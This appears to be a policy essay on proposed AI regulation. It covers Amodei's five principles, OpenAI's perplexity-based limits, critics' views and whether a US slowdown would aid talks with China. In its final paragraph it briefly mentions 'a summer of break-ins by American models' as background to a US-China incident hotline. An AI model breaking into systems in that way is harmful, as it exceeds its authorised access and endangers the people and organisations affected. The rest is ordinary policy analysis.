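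SB 53 and the RAISE Act protect smaller companies by applying their main duties only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether this spares them the cost of complying, and suggests judging such exemptions by their actual effect on companies. For example, a startup that sells to a large developer may have to meet that customer's requirements anyway.

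By June 2026 Amodei had decided that publishing frameworks was not enough. He wanted compulsory tests and a government agency able to block dangerous models, as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. But in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he doubted that politicians would move quickly, so in September he proposed that companies begin setting standards voluntarily while the laws were on their way.

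### Amodei's five principles and OpenAI's shared limits

In his November essay, Amodei described Anthropic's measures as first steps towards a federal law with five parts. Mynavi News lists all five. The last column gives the closest measure that Anthropic already takes voluntarily.

| Principle | What the law would require | Anthropic's nearest voluntary step |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before release and at the start of training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Published risk reports |
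| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block release, training or internal use | Outside testing, but nobody outside can block a model |
| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access at every frontier company | METR's team |
| A limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much better model helps to build the next | A 14-day wait, as a trial |
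| Pacing | Power to stop a model that reaches a set capability without matching safety and security | Postponed pretraining and releases |

States could pass stricter rules in most areas, and a company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Amodei wants a law because the public is at risk if even one company defects, and because "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). His concern about a single defector is a political version of the unilateralist's curse.

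On this view, a voluntary pause is more valuable as a demonstration than for the weeks it gains. A company that has tried a 14-day wait can tell legislators what burdens it creates and which loopholes engineers find. The argument is good if Anthropic publishes what it learns. But its experience is less useful for predicting how the reluctant companies that make a rule necessary would behave under it.

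The shared standards that Altman and Brockman proposed on the same day might be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A common number would be easier to enforce than a judgement about whether a model is safe. Mowshowitz called OpenAI's release of its perplexity figures an excellent sign. But a limit on perplexity would mostly restrain pretraining. Companies could stay within it and still advance quickly through reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text.

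The AI Futures Project supports Amodei's first three principles and would also let the government block models. Lifland expects officials to make contested judgements because the science of measuring risk is so poor, but he prefers that to letting companies weigh public danger against their own profits. He disagrees with Amodei about pacing. Amodei would stop a model that crosses a capability threshold without adequate safety, while Lifland would limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Lifland's limit seems easier to check, since an inspector can count chips more reliably than measure safety, but it would also slow harmless work.

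Some critics object to who would have control under Amodei's proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei proposed slower development. By contrast, the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam told readers that Amodei had spent pages on controlling AI and none on controlling the officials who would have the power to switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei does ask for a defined administrative process to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions, but he leaves its design to others.

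A law may become more likely in January 2027, when the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, told Stanton she expected them to regulate AI more actively, possibly with some Republican support. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expected President Trump to veto whatever they passed. If he is right, other companies will remain free to ignore Anthropic's example for at least two more years, except where state laws stop them.

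### Would a slowdown open talks with China or hand it the lead?

Even a federal law would bind only companies under US jurisdiction. Opponents of slowing down therefore argue that the United States would lose its lead to China. According to Alberto, Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei shares part of this concern and opposes a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

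He proposes slowing down American companies while holding China back by other means. He wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, a block on Chinese use of foreign data centres, better protection against theft and a crackdown on distillation. If these measures lengthen the American lead, companies can use more of it to work on safety. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is already large enough for reasonable precautions and that there are other ways to manage the risk.

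The AI Futures Project wants a pause in American research, partly to persuade China to negotiate. The pause could do this by sending a credible signal, because a government that only wanted its rival to relax would be unlikely to stop its own companies.

The longer the talks last, the more of their lead American developers would lose. With a lead of about seven months, they would still be about four months ahead after a failed three-month pause if Chinese developers kept their usual pace. The remaining lead might be somewhat larger, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from. A pause of a year would probably put China ahead. The project's fallback is to resume if China refuses to agree, so the main danger is that American leaders fail to recognise a refusal in time, or that Chinese leaders prolong the talks while their companies catch up.

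China would also have to believe the signal. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI through technological barriers and to preserve American dominance. This reaction was predictable, because the plan combined slower American development with stricter export controls. The controls protect the lead that would let American companies slow down without falling behind, but they also make the plan look less like an offer. China would be less likely to mistake a full pause for containment, but getting an American president to accept one would be much harder.

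In September the White House agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds in a footnote. The agreement followed a state visit by Xi Jinping and a summer of break-ins by American models, so there is little reason to credit any company's pause for it. The hotline could give each country earlier news of a serious accident in the other, but it does not slow AI development in either one.
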